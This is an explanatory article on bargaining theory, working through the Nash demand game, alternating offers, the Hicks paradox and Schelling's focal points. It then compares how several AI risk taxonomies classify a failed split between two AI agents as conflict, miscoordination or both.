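# Bargaining impasse over a shared surplus: failed coordination, conflict over shares, or both

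## Splitting a surplus when any deal beats none

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how parties divide a gain they can have only by agreeing. A buyer and a seller may bargain over a price, a union and a firm over wages, or two states over a border. Many possible deals would leave both sides better off than no deal, and each side prefers some of those deals to others. The parties often reach an agreement, but sometimes they insist on incompatible terms and get nothing.

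The modern theory goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) open their survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, with his 1950 definition that two individuals bargain when they can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". They remark that nearly all human interaction fits this definition. Before Nash, economists tended to attribute the division to a vague "bargaining ability", and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, thought it would depend on psychological traits outside their models.

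### The $100 game

Ann and Ben can share $100. Each writes down a number of dollars, from 0 to 100, without seeing what the other writes. If the two numbers add up to 100 or less, each gets the amount they wrote. If they add up to more, both get nothing.

Economists call this the Nash demand game, after the version in Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). It is also called "divide the dollar" and "splitting a pie". Rasmusen, in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), considers it the most natural way to model bargaining.

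A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if there is no deal, here $0 for each. The surplus is the parties' total gain from a deal compared with no deal, here the full $100. If Ann had a standing offer of $20 elsewhere, which she would lose by dealing with Ben, her disagreement payoff would be $20 and the surplus only $80. The game also applies to sales. If a seller would accept as little as $400 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $500, the surplus is also $100, and the price decides how they split it.

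A negotiation ends in an impasse when the parties reach no deal even though some deal would have left both better off. If a seller wants at least $500 and a buyer will pay no more than $400, their failure to agree is not an impasse, because no price would have left both better off.

Each outcome can be plotted as a point on a chart, with Ann's dollars on one axis and Ben's on the other. The outcomes that add up to 100 form a line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). This line is the Pareto frontier, where no change can make one party better off without making the other worse off. The impasse is at (0, 0). Ann and Ben can both gain by moving from there to the line, but along the line, every extra dollar for Ann is a dollar less for Ben. Nash described the interests of two such people as "neither completely opposed nor completely coincident", and games of this type are usually called mixed-motive games.

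### Which demands hold together

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Nash (1951) built his theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* on this idea, assuming that players act independently and without communicating.

Suppose Ann demands 60 and Ben demands 40. If Ann raises her demand to 61, the total exceeds 100 and she gets nothing. If she lowers it to 59, she gets 59 instead of 60. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so the pair of demands is an equilibrium. So is any pair in which Ann demands x and Ben demands 100 − x, for x between 0 and 100, because asking for more prevents a deal and asking for less means getting less. Even 100 for Ann and 0 for Ben is an equilibrium, because Ben would still get nothing if he asked for more. There are infinitely many such pairs, including 50–50, 70–30 and, in Rasmusen's list, 50.55–49.45.

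Now suppose both demand 100. The total is 200, so both get nothing. Ann can't do better by changing only her own demand, because any positive demand added to Ben's 100 still exceeds the limit, and a demand of 0 fits but gets her 0. Ben is in the same position, so the impasse at (100, 100) is also an equilibrium.

No other pair of fixed demands is an equilibrium. If the demands total less than 100, either party can claim the remainder. If they total more than 100 and Ben has asked for less than 100, Ann can cut her demand to what he has left and get something instead of nothing. Binmore and colleagues state more generally that in the Nash demand game, every efficient pair of demands that leaves neither party below its disagreement payoff is an equilibrium, and that "Other equilibria result in disagreement".

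The (100, 100) equilibrium rests on each party's certainty that the other will demand everything. If Ann thought that Ben might ask for 70, and was sure that he would not ask for 0, she would do better by demanding 30 than 100. In a related model where each player picks a level of toughness, Rasmusen calls the comparable breakdown equilibria "uninteresting" and assumes a tiny cost of toughness to eliminate them. That assumption is reasonable for explaining how people divide a surplus, but less so for explaining why they sometimes fail to, because two parties who each expect the other to demand everything have no reason, acting alone, to ask for less.

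A more familiar impasse occurs when Ann and Ben both write 60. Ann's demand is part of the equilibrium that gives her 60 and Ben 40, while Ben's is part of the one that gives him 60 and Ann 40. The pair (60, 60) is not itself an equilibrium, because on learning that Ben had asked for 60, Ann would wish she had asked for 40. She would have no such regret after (100, 100). An impasse can therefore be either an equilibrium or a mismatch between two equilibria, and the observed outcome, no deal, is the same in both cases.

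Parties can also randomise their demands, and Rasmusen points to families of equilibria in which they do. In one of them, each player demands either 30 or 70. A player will randomise only if both demands bring in the same amount on average. A demand of 30 always leads to a deal, so it always brings in 30. A demand of 70 succeeds only when the other side demands 30, so it brings in 30 on average if that happens three times in seven. Each player therefore demands 70 with probability 4/7, and both do so with probability 16/49, or about one time in three. With demands of 40 and 60, they clash one time in nine. The more lopsided the possible deals, the more often the parties end up with nothing. These impasses are mismatches, but they occur in equilibrium because neither party could gain by altering its own odds.

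### One offer or many

Divide-the-dollar is also the name of a slower game. In the demand game, both parties state their demands once, at the same time. In the alternating-offers form, which Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, Ann proposes a split and Ben accepts or refuses. If he refuses, then after a delay he makes a counter-offer, which Ann can accept or refuse, and so on without limit. Neither is bound by earlier offers. They have a reason to settle because $100 next month is worth a little less to them than $100 today.

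A clash also destroys more in the demand game, where incompatible demands eliminate the whole $100 at once. Under alternating offers, a refusal destroys only part of it, and Ann and Ben lose everything only if they keep refusing forever, an outcome that Binmore and colleagues call "perpetual disagreement or impasse".

Repeated offers also change which threats are credible. Ann's written demand for 99 stands whatever Ben wrote. But if she only announces during a long haggle that she will refuse anything under 99, and Ben counters with an even split, she would be foolish to refuse it. Theorists therefore look for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the parties would carry out every threat when the time came. Under Rubinstein's assumptions about impatience, there is only one such equilibrium, and in it the parties agree in the first round.

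Small changes to the rules can make many outcomes possible again. If Ann and Ben could split the $100 only in whole dollars, and each round of delay reduced the value of a deal by less than 1 per cent, any division could be the outcome. Binmore and colleagues derive this result for a single dollar split in whole cents, though they consider such cases unusual.

### Three neighbouring games

The table shows a simplified version of the $100 game in which each party may demand only 40 or 60. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

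| | Ben demands 40 | Ben demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Ann demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Ann and Ben both want to avoid the bottom right cell, but they disagree about which of the two efficient deals, top right or bottom left, they should reach instead.

By comparison, two drivers who meet on a narrow road in a country with no traffic rules pass safely if both keep to their left or both keep to their right.

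| | Ben keeps left | Ben keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann keeps right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

The two drivers face a pure coordination problem because neither cares which side they use, as long as both pick the same one. If they collide, rivalry is not the cause. Either could have prevented the crash by telling the other which side he would take, and neither has any reason to lie. In the $100 game, Ann would like to tell Ben that she is asking for $60 and he had better ask for $40, but Ben would like to tell her that he is the one asking for $60. Commitment, a step that penalizes or rules out retreat from a demand, can therefore win a bargainer a larger share, but it would win a driver nothing.

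In the prisoner's dilemma each party decides whether to keep a promise or break it.

| | Ben keeps it | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann keeps it** | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| **Ann breaks it** | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

This is also a mixed-motive game. Both prefer 50 each to 20 each, but each would most like to break the promise while the other keeps it. The only equilibrium is for both to break it. Whatever Ben does, Ann gets more by breaking her promise (70 against 50, or 20 against 0), and the same is true for Ben. They can predict each other perfectly and still end up with 20 each. In the $100 game, if Ann expects Ben to ask for 40, asking for 60 is the best she can do, and once both expect a particular split, neither gains by departing from it. The temptation to break an agreement therefore explains the loss in the prisoner's dilemma but not the lost $100.

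The last game is zero-sum. Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins $10 from Ben if the sides match, and Ben wins $10 from Ann if they don't.

| | Ben shows heads | Ben shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann shows heads** | 10, −10 | −10, 10 |
| **Ann shows tails** | −10, 10 | 10, −10 |

Here Ann and Ben have no interest in common, because whatever Ann wins, Ben loses. Every outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, and an impasse is impossible because there is no surplus to waste. Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* accordingly classed bargaining as a nonzero-sum game.

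Still, bargaining contains a zero-sum contest, which one of Nash's own extensions of the demand game isolates. He added an opening stage in which each party commits to a threat, meaning what it will do if there is no deal. A further refinement leads the parties to agree whatever the threats are, so they no longer risk losing the $100, and the threats can affect only who gets more. Binmore and colleagues class this contest as strictly competitive, with preferences "diametrically opposed".

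### The Hicks paradox

Labour economists puzzled over the wasted surplus well before Nash wrote. In a strike, workers lose wages and the firm loses output, and the two sides commonly end up with a contract they could have signed on the first day. In September 2007, when about 73,000 members of the United Auto Workers walked out at General Motors, Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007) quoted the economist John Kennan on why strikes are hard to explain. Kennan argued that if a theory predicts when a strike will occur and how it will end, the parties can agree to that ending in advance and avoid these losses.

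Suppose a union and a firm have $100 to divide, and a good theory predicts that they will lose $20 to a strike and then settle on $48 for the union and $32 for the firm. If both sides believe the prediction, they can sign at once for $58 and $42, which leaves each $10 better off. But then there is no strike, and the prediction is wrong. Any theory of strikes between rational parties who know the theory seems to refute itself in this way.

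Economists call this the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks, who wrote about the subject in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). In *Delayed Agreements and Nonexpected Utility*, Fershtman, Safra and Vincent (1991) apply the name more broadly, to any unexplained and wasteful delay in reaching agreement.

The paradox is consistent with the impasse equilibrium at (100, 100) because the two concern different moves. An equilibrium rules out only the gains a party could make by changing its own plan while the other's stays fixed. To escape a predicted strike, both sides must change their plans together. Two parties who write their demands in separate rooms cannot do this, but a union and a firm that can talk for months apparently can, which is why their failures are so puzzling.

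Hicks thought that the "majority of actual strikes are doubtless the result of faulty negotiation", as quoted in *Why Are There Strikes?* (Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas, 2020). Ashenfelter and Johnson (1969) cite his claim that "adequate knowledge will always make a settlement possible". But they also report that he thought some strikes were inevitable if unions were to keep managers convinced that strikes were an effective weapon. Those strikes are not mistakes, because the union gives up money now for a better share later.

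Ashenfelter and Johnson tried to resolve the paradox by treating union leaders and members separately. In their model, the members expect more than the firm will pay. The leaders know this, but they would rather sit through a strike than sign a contract that the members resent. Lost wages then lower the members' expectations until the leaders can safely sign. The model's testable predictions, such as fewer strikes when unemployment is high, matched the data. Chun and colleagues object that the model avoids the paradox instead of resolving it, because only the firm chooses its best course while the union concedes by a fixed rule. The objection seems right, since members who could foresee how far their expectations would fall would have no reason to strike first.

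In the 1980s, most economists who wanted to explain disputes between rational parties turned to private information, such as a firm's knowledge of its own profits. But disputes occur even when the parties know what is at stake. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had people play laboratory games of complete information in which they bargained over a sum that shrank while they disagreed. Disagreements were frequent and did not disappear over time, which makes it hard to attribute them to inexperience. Subjects may still have misjudged how stubborn the other person was, so the experiment does not rule out every kind of private information.

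In theory, bargaining can be wasteful even under full information. Binmore and colleagues report that many subgame-perfect equilibria exist when each round of alternating offers costs both parties the same fixed sum, rather than a percentage of the deal. They also report that if this sum is at most a third of the surplus, the parties in some of these equilibria reject offers before they agree. They therefore call it "questionable" that rational and fully informed bargainers must reach an efficient outcome.

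The strike at General Motors could be either kind of failure. On Hicks's general view, it probably resulted from faulty negotiation. The New York Times wrote of a union that had to "draw a line in the sand", and Marginal Revolution guessed that the workers had somehow committed themselves in advance to holding out. Such a commitment wins a larger share if the firm gives way, but wastes the gains from a deal if it doesn't.

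Ann and Ben's demands of $60 each raise the same difficulty, even though nothing was hidden and nobody else was involved. If either had written 40, they would have shared the full $100, so many writers would call their failure to match strategies miscoordination. But each wrote 60 to get the larger part, which is a conflict over shares, meaning that they preferred different deals among several that would have benefited both. It is unclear whether they lost the $100 because their strategies didn't match or because they wanted different splits.

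## How AI risk taxonomies label a failed deal

Suppose that Ann and Ben are AI agents, programs that act with little supervision for a person or firm, called the principal. They have different principals, and each has demanded $60 of the $100. AI risk researchers expect such encounters to become common and have drawn up taxonomies of how they can go wrong. Depending on the taxonomy, this impasse counts as a conflict, a miscoordination, or both.

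### Conflict by definition

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and by whether their goals are identical, mixed or opposed. It calls undesirable cooperation, such as price-fixing, collusion. When desirable cooperation fails, it calls the failure miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals are mixed. Several later taxonomies borrow from this one.

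Agents share a goal here only if they have "identical preferences over outcomes", like members of a team that wins or loses a prize together. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win do not share a goal. Hammond and colleagues think shared goals in this sense are rare among humans, since even teammates care who scores the winning point, but a developer can easily give several AI agents the same goal.

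They illustrate miscoordination with their own experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. Although neither copy had anything to gain from blocking the road, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

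Ann and Ben don't meet this standard, because Ann prefers the deal that gives her 60 and Ben prefers the one that gives him 60. Their failure is therefore a conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as any outcome of a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier. This classification applies regardless of why each agent asked for 60, whether both were greedy, both were misinformed about the other, or one meant to write 40 and made a typing error.

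In a footnote, Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that other writers often use "conflict" more narrowly. They chose the word to distinguish these failures from miscoordination. Their definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also an overfished lake. It also covers a case few people would call conflict, in which Ann and Ben are both too generous. Each asks for $40 and gets it, and the remaining $20 goes to nobody, which puts the outcome below the frontier.

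### Where the line loosens

Elsewhere in the same work, Hammond and colleagues draw the boundary less firmly, allowing that miscoordination can also occur between agents whose goals differ slightly, if they have a substantial interest in common. Their example is two self-driving cars on the same road. Either might gain a little from overtaking riskily, but both would lose far more in a collision.

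On this reasoning, the classification depends on how much each party gains from reaching any deal compared with how much more they gain from the better one. If the only possible deals were 51–49 and 49–51, Ann would gain at least $49 from either deal and only $2 more from the better one. That case is much like the two cars. If the only deals were 90–10 and 10–90, she would gain $10 from the worse deal and $80 more from the better one. Hammond and colleagues set no threshold, so it is unclear how a dispute over 60–40 should be classified.

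They also list multiple equilibria among the possible causes of conflict. In their example, which is essentially the $100 game, the parties make incompatible demands on a resource they could split in several ways. They follow this example with a reference back to their section on miscoordination. They later write that safe Pareto improvements, which change how delegates play without leaving any principal worse off, are meant to help avoid "miscoordination in mixed-motive settings", although the strict definition rules out miscoordination in such settings.

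The work has 44 authors, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, so some inconsistency is expected. But these passages all depart from the definition in the same way, by describing a mismatch of strategies when they explain how agents with mixed motives end up with nothing.

### Conflict as the outcome, miscoordination as the cause

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) applies both words to the same event. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and asks why rational agents would act in ways that leave all of them worse off than they could be, a question that resembles the Hicks paradox. Clifton calls an outcome a costly conflict if there is another outcome that every agent involved prefers. The definition applies however similar the agents' goals are, so even two drivers who collide because they chose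 different sides of the road are in conflict.

Clifton then discusses three causes at length. One is private information that an agent has reason to hide, which doesn't apply here because Ann and Ben each know everything about the game except what the other will write. Another is an inability to make binding promises, which explains the prisoner's dilemma but not the lost $100. This leaves miscoordination, in which peaceful equilibria exist but the agents fail to reach one.

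His central example is incompatible commitments. Each agent binds itself to accept only certain settlements, without knowing what the other has bound itself to. Their commitments can be incompatible even if both agents choose as well as they can. Suppose each may demand only $40 or $60. Demanding $40 guarantees Ann $40, while demanding $60 brings her $60 if Ben demands $40 and nothing otherwise. Demanding $60 is therefore better on average if she thinks the chance that Ben will demand $40 is above two in three. If Ben is equally optimistic about her, both demand $60 and get nothing.

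In an appendix, Clifton divides all the causes of conflict into two groups. A theorist can model equilibrium-compatible conflicts as an equilibrium, in which the agents know each other's strategies, apart from any private information, and respond to them as well as they can. This group includes private information, the inability to commit, indivisible prizes that the parties cannot allot by lottery, and cases in which the agents settle into a bad equilibrium although a better one exists. Equilibrium-incompatible conflicts arise because agents don't know each other's strategies. They include miscoordination and an unusual case in which an agent refuses to cooperate because it fears that others punish cooperators.

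The division separates impasses that can look alike. When Ann and Ben both demand 100, they are in a bad equilibrium, a case that Clifton thinks unlikely and leaves out of his main text. If both demand 60 because each expects the other to ask for 40, they have miscoordinated. But they can also both demand 60 in the equilibrium where each randomises between 40 and 60 and knows the other's odds exactly. An observer who saw only the two demands of 60 could not tell which of these had happened.

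Clifton also considers agents for whom conflict is not costly. An unforgiving agent, for instance, would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement other than its favourite. Two such agents with different favourites would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, but their failure to agree would not be an impasse, because no settlement would leave both better off by their own standards.

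In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, a poster presented at the Safe and Trustworthy AI Workshop 2022 in London, DiGiovanni and Clifton explicitly classify bargaining problems as one of two kinds of miscoordination, alongside pure coordination failures. They use "conflict" to mean any failure to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome. Agents miscoordinate when each tries to play the same equilibrium as the other, but their beliefs lead them to strategies from different equilibria. In a pure coordination failure, both agents prefer the same outcome, like two people who want to meet in New York but have not arranged a place. In a bargaining problem, the best outcome for one agent is not the best for the other, as in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The failed $100 split would be a bargaining problem, and so a case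 of miscoordination.

The placement is based on what better technology could achieve. If agents could commit to cooperate on the condition that their counterparts do the same, an efficient equilibrium would always exist when agents have no private information. With a similar device for disclosing information, one would exist even when they do. But these devices don't ensure that both agents choose the same equilibrium when there are several. The $100 game already has many efficient equilibria without any devices, so the agents' remaining problem is to pick the same one.

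### A coordination problem with mixed motives

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) classifies a game before anyone plays it. It defines a coordination problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that players can reach only through coordinated action. The problem is a pure coordination problem if the players have identical interests among these equilibria, and a bargaining problem, or "mixed-motive coordination problem", if their preferences conflict. On this definition, a bargaining problem involves both coordination and conflict, so one need not choose between the two descriptions.

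AI risk taxonomies use the term "coordination failure" when agents cannot agree because their principals trained them on different ideas of fairness. They illustrate this normative disagreement with two agents who can attend a Bach or a Stravinsky concert and get nothing if they go to different ones. Bach is worth 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. A principal who wants the largest total would choose Bach (5 against 4), while one who cares most about the worse-off party would choose Stravinsky (2 against 1). A third might follow Nash and maximise the product of the two payoffs. The product is 4 at either concert, but a fair coin toss gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5. Each principle is defensible, but agents that follow different ones can fail to coordinate, as some did in Stastny and colleagues' experiments.

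In the original $100 game, Ann and Ben are in identical positions, and none of these principles gives a reason to depart from an even split. Their demands of $60 each are therefore hard to explain as a disagreement about fairness. But suppose Ann has her $20 offer elsewhere. She might think it fair to divide the remaining $80 equally, which would give her $60 in all. Ben might think it fair to divide the whole $100 equally and ask for $50. Their demands add up to $110, so they fail to agree even though each asked only for what seemed fair to them.

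### Preferences, outcomes and causes

The table compares the labels for four failures.

| What happened | Hammond and colleagues | Clifton | Stastny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drivers choose different sides and collide | Miscoordination | Conflict, caused by miscoordination | Failure in a pure coordination problem |
| Ann and Ben both demand 60, each expecting the other to ask for 40 | Conflict | Conflict, caused by miscoordination | Failure in a bargaining problem |
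| Ann and Ben both demand 100, each expecting the other to do so | Conflict | Conflict, caused by settling into a bad equilibrium | Failure in a bargaining problem |
| Ann and Ben both break their promise in the prisoner's dilemma | Conflict | Conflict, caused by inability to commit | Failure in a social dilemma |

The labels vary in large part because they describe different things. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination from conflict by the agents' preferences. Clifton uses "conflict" for an outcome and "miscoordination" for one of its causes. Stastny and colleagues label the type of game, which depends on its equilibria and how the players rank them. Clifton is an author of all these works, including the poster, so the differences probably don't reflect a dispute between rival schools.

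To this extent, the disagreement is about words. Everyone involved could accept that Ann and Ben prefer different deals, that both would rather have had either deal than nothing, and that their demands belong to different equilibria. The meaning of "conflict" can vary widely even when the facts are agreed. In the 1996 paper *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, agents are in conflict only if there is no deal that both would accept. A seller who wants at least $500 and a buyer who will pay at most $400 are in conflict in this sense, but Ann and Ben are not. In Hammond and colleagues' sense, Ann and Ben are in conflict because they missed a better outcome, and the seller and the buyer are not, because no better outcome was available to them.

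The labels also come with different predictions. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, since agents with the same preferences can follow a plan that one of them announces. They are less hopeful about conflict, which greater capabilities could make worse, because it stems from what the agents want. But Clifton does not expect better commitment and disclosure to eliminate miscoordination, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, warned in April 2026 that the ability to make binding commitments could even make miscoordination worse by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands. Anyone who combined Clifton's label "miscoordination" with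 the forecast from Hammond and colleagues would conclude that impasses like Ann and Ben's should disappear as AI improves, which neither work supports.

### Taxonomies of 2026

Other writers have since used these labels to propose remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, calls miscoordination a "proper failure", in which agents do not reach their objectives, and suggests solutions that include communication standards and shared conventions. It says that conflict follows from the nature of agents that maximise their own utility, and that safety training may not prevent it. Ann and Ben's impasse fits neither description well. Both get nothing, so it is a failure by their own standards, but a communication standard would only help each of them tell the other that it wanted 60.

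The closest match to a failed negotiation is in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal paper that discusses bargaining between AI agents. In that paper, conflict arises when agents with divergent interests "are unable to reach mutually acceptable outcomes". This wording covers Ann and Ben, but it also seems to cover the seller and buyer who had no mutually acceptable price. The difference matters to a market designer because better bargaining could help Ann and Ben, while the seller and buyer are right to walk away.

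Two broader classifications from 2026 each omit one of the two labels. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists coordination failures, in which agents work at cross-purposes, among multi-agent risks but has no separate entry for conflict. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, mentions conflict and collusion in its definition of multi-agent risks but not miscoordination. The same impasse would probably count as a coordination failure under the first and as a conflict under the second, so counts of either kind of failure are hard to compare across sources.

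### When the contest causes the mismatch

Separating preferences from causes clears up much of the confusion, but one can be the source of the other. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni considers AI bargainers that can make fully credible commitments and have overcome any problem of private information. He asks why they would still make incompatible demands, which he calls miscoordination. In his view, saying that they failed at "equilibrium selection" points towards the problem without explaining it.

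Suppose Ann and Ben each submit a program to bargain for them, and Ben can read Ann's program before he writes his own. Reading it would let him make sure their demands are compatible. But Ann may reason that a bargainer who reads first probably plans to adapt to what he sees. She then has an incentive to write a program that demands more if Ben has read it. Ben can foresee this, so he may prefer to submit his program without reading hers and risk incompatible demands for the chance of a better deal.

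Ben could instead write a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash, but Ann would have the same incentive to demand more from such a program. The two also cannot count on thinking alike. Even if they share a theory of rational choice, they may model the situation differently or give weight to different evidence. DiGiovanni argues only that capable agents have no guaranteed way to avoid a clash, not that a clash is inevitable or that it is always rational to risk one.

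In Clifton's taxonomy this impasse would be miscoordination, because neither agent knew what the other would demand. But Ben could have found out, and he chose not to because knowing might have reduced his share. A driver would have no such reason to avoid finding out which side of the road the other driver would take.

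## The argument that an impasse is failed coordination

Ann and Ben each demanded $60 of the $100 and got nothing. Someone who thinks that this was a failure of coordination can argue as follows:

1. Both parties prefer every deal under discussion to no deal.
2. Many of these deals are equilibria.
3. Each party would have taken less if it had known that the other would not move.
4. Therefore, the parties lost the surplus because their expectations did not match.

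*Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of laboratory research, describes bargaining in much the same way. The parties rank the possible agreements differently but share an interest in avoiding disagreement, so they face a problem of equilibrium selection.

### What each party would have accepted

Some deals are no better than no deal for one of the parties. Ben gains nothing from a deal that gives Ann the full $100, and he may prefer to walk away from a 90–10 split if he finds $10 insulting. The argument therefore has to be limited to deals that both parties prefer to none. This restriction barely weakens the argument, because an impasse by definition means that the parties missed at least one such deal.

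The claim that each party would have taken less comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer "always would take less rather than reach no agreement at all". The two sides reach a bargain when one makes a final concession because it thinks the other won't concede. In one of his examples, two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for only one. Either driver would back up if he were certain that the other would not.

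This describes Ann and Ben's demands of $60 well, but not the equilibrium in which both demand $100. It also does not apply to a party that has already committed to a demand, although that party might have chosen differently before committing.

If just one of them, Ann or Ben, had known the other's demand, they would have reached a deal and saved the $100, but the one who didn't know would have got the $60. Better information would therefore also have decided who got more, depending on which of them had it.

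The best reason to accept the conclusion comes from comparing failed bargains with successful ones. Suppose Ann and Ben bargain ten times and reach a deal in nine of them. They wanted different deals all ten times, so that conflict can't explain why only one attempt failed. In the failed attempt, unlike in the other nine, each was wrong about what the other would ask for.

The comparison does not rule out rivalry as a cause of failure, because rivalry can contribute even if it is always present, much as dry grass contributes to a fire that needs a spark. Mismatched expectations may explain why a particular negotiation failed, but how often negotiations fail also depends on how strong the rivalry is. For instance, parties who randomise their demands clash more often when the possible deals are more lopsided.

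### Focal points

If many deals are equilibria, something has to lead both parties to the same one. Schelling's explanation was the focal point, a solution that stands out to both parties and that each expects the other to choose. He developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) and tried it out on small, informal samples.

One of the problems Schelling posed was the $100 game. Of 40 people, 36 asked for exactly $50, and two others asked for $49 and $49.99. If he had paired the 40 at random, at least nine pairs in ten would have reached a deal. The game has infinitely many equilibria, but almost everyone picked the same one without communicating.

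People also settled on focal points that put them at a disadvantage. In another game, two players each named heads or tails and got nothing unless they matched. Heads paid $3 to player A and $2 to player B, and tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, but so did 15 of 22 B's, who would have earned more from matching on tails. Schelling thought this much better than chance. The improvement was fairly small, since random pairs of these players would have matched about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for coin tosses. But if every player had named the side that paid them $3, no pair would have matched.

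Details that make no difference to the payoffs can change which split stands out. Schelling told two people with incomes of $100 and $150 that they had to pay $25 in tax between them. Each wrote down a share without consulting the other, and if the shares added up to less than $25, each had to pay the full $25. This is equivalent to dividing a $25 refund, so an even split was available here too. Yet 12 of 16 people divided the tax in proportion to income, $10 from the poorer person and $15 from the richer. When Schelling added information about family size and spending habits, most people chose an even split.

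Schelling argued that focal points matter even when the parties can talk, because they still need a point at which to stop conceding. A bargainer who retreats from demanding 60 per cent to demanding 50 can plausibly refuse to go further, because 50 differs in kind from the numbers around it. If she retreats to 49, the other side will expect her to keep retreating. He thought this was why so many long negotiations end in a round number, an even split or the terms of some earlier agreement. It may also explain why mediators can bring about a deal simply by proposing one.

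Focal points support the view that bargaining is partly a coordination problem, but they make the two demands of $60 harder to explain. Ann and Ben were in identical positions, and almost anyone would see 50–50 as the obvious split. If both saw it and asked for more anyway, the lack of a focal point did not cause the impasse. Failed coordination explains an impasse more convincingly when the parties' positions differ and no single split is obvious.

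### Does theory single out one split?

Another objection is that rational parties don't need focal points, because each can calculate the correct split. Nash offered two ways to calculate it. One starts from axioms that any reasonable solution should satisfy. The other models the negotiation as the demand game and tries to eliminate all but one of its equilibria.

In the ordinary demand game over $100, the parties' demands always succeed if they total $100 or less and always fail if they total more. Nash "smoothed" the game by making the chance of success fall steeply rather than all at once, so that demands totaling slightly more than $100 sometimes succeed. One could think of the parties as slightly unsure how much there is to divide.

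Suppose Ann asks for about $70 and Ben for about $30, and that adding a dollar to either demand would raise the chance of failure by two percentage points. Ann would gain $1 but lose an average of $1.40 (2 per cent of $70), so she should ask for less. Ben would gain $1 and lose an average of only 60 cents, so he should ask for more. The gain equals the average loss for both of them only when each asks for about $50.

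*Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench* (Duman and Trockel, 2020) analyses a family of games in which the chance of a deal falls gradually, instead of dropping straight to zero, once the demands total more than $100. When the fall is fairly steep, each party asks for about $50.50, and the deal succeeds about 99 times in 100. As the fall gets steeper, the demands approach $50. The impasse in which both parties demand the full $100 also disappears, because a party that asks for less now has some chance of being paid.

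More generally, smoothing leads to the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. To calculate it, Ann must know Ben's disagreement payoff and how he values each possible deal. Nash assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed of each other's preferences. The smoothing argument also requires that both have the same slope in mind and that each is confident the other does.

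In *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa accepted Nash's mathematics but wrote that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel quote this doubt and add another, that the slopes earlier theorists used treat the two parties alike. If Ben's chance of being paid fell slightly more than twice as fast as Ann's when they went over the limit, the same procedure would select 70–30 instead. With suitable slopes, any split that gives both parties something can be the only one that survives. The even split therefore results from treating the parties alike, which is sensible when nothing distinguishes them but is close to Schelling's point that symmetry stands out.

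Rubinstein's alternating offers lead to a single split in another way. Suppose each round of delay makes a deal worth 10 per cent less, so $100 in the next round is worth $90 now, a discount factor of 0.9. Let x be the amount that goes to whoever makes the current offer. If Ben refuses Ann's offer, he makes the next one and gets x a round later, which is worth 0.9x to him now. Ann must therefore offer him 0.9x, which leaves her with 100 − 0.9x. Her amount is also x, so x = 100 − 0.9x, which gives x = 100/1.9, or about $52.60. Ben accepts the other $47.40 because waiting would bring him no more. With a discount factor of 0.99, Ann gets $50.25, so her advantage from going first almost disappears.

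This calculation also depends on what the parties know about each other. If Ben's discount factor were 0.8 and both knew it, Ann would get about $71.40. If she mistakenly believed it was 0.8, she would offer him about $28.60, and he would refuse if he expected $47.40. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information about Time Preferences*, found that when one party doesn't know which of two types the opponent is, the outcome depends on that party's initial beliefs.

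Even fully informed parties may face several equilibria if the model is slightly richer. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the parties play another game during each round without a deal, much as a union and a firm must decide how to act while they have no contract. If the parties are patient enough, the model can have many subgame-perfect equilibria, including some with long delays. In other versions of the model, there is still only one equilibrium, in which the parties agree immediately.

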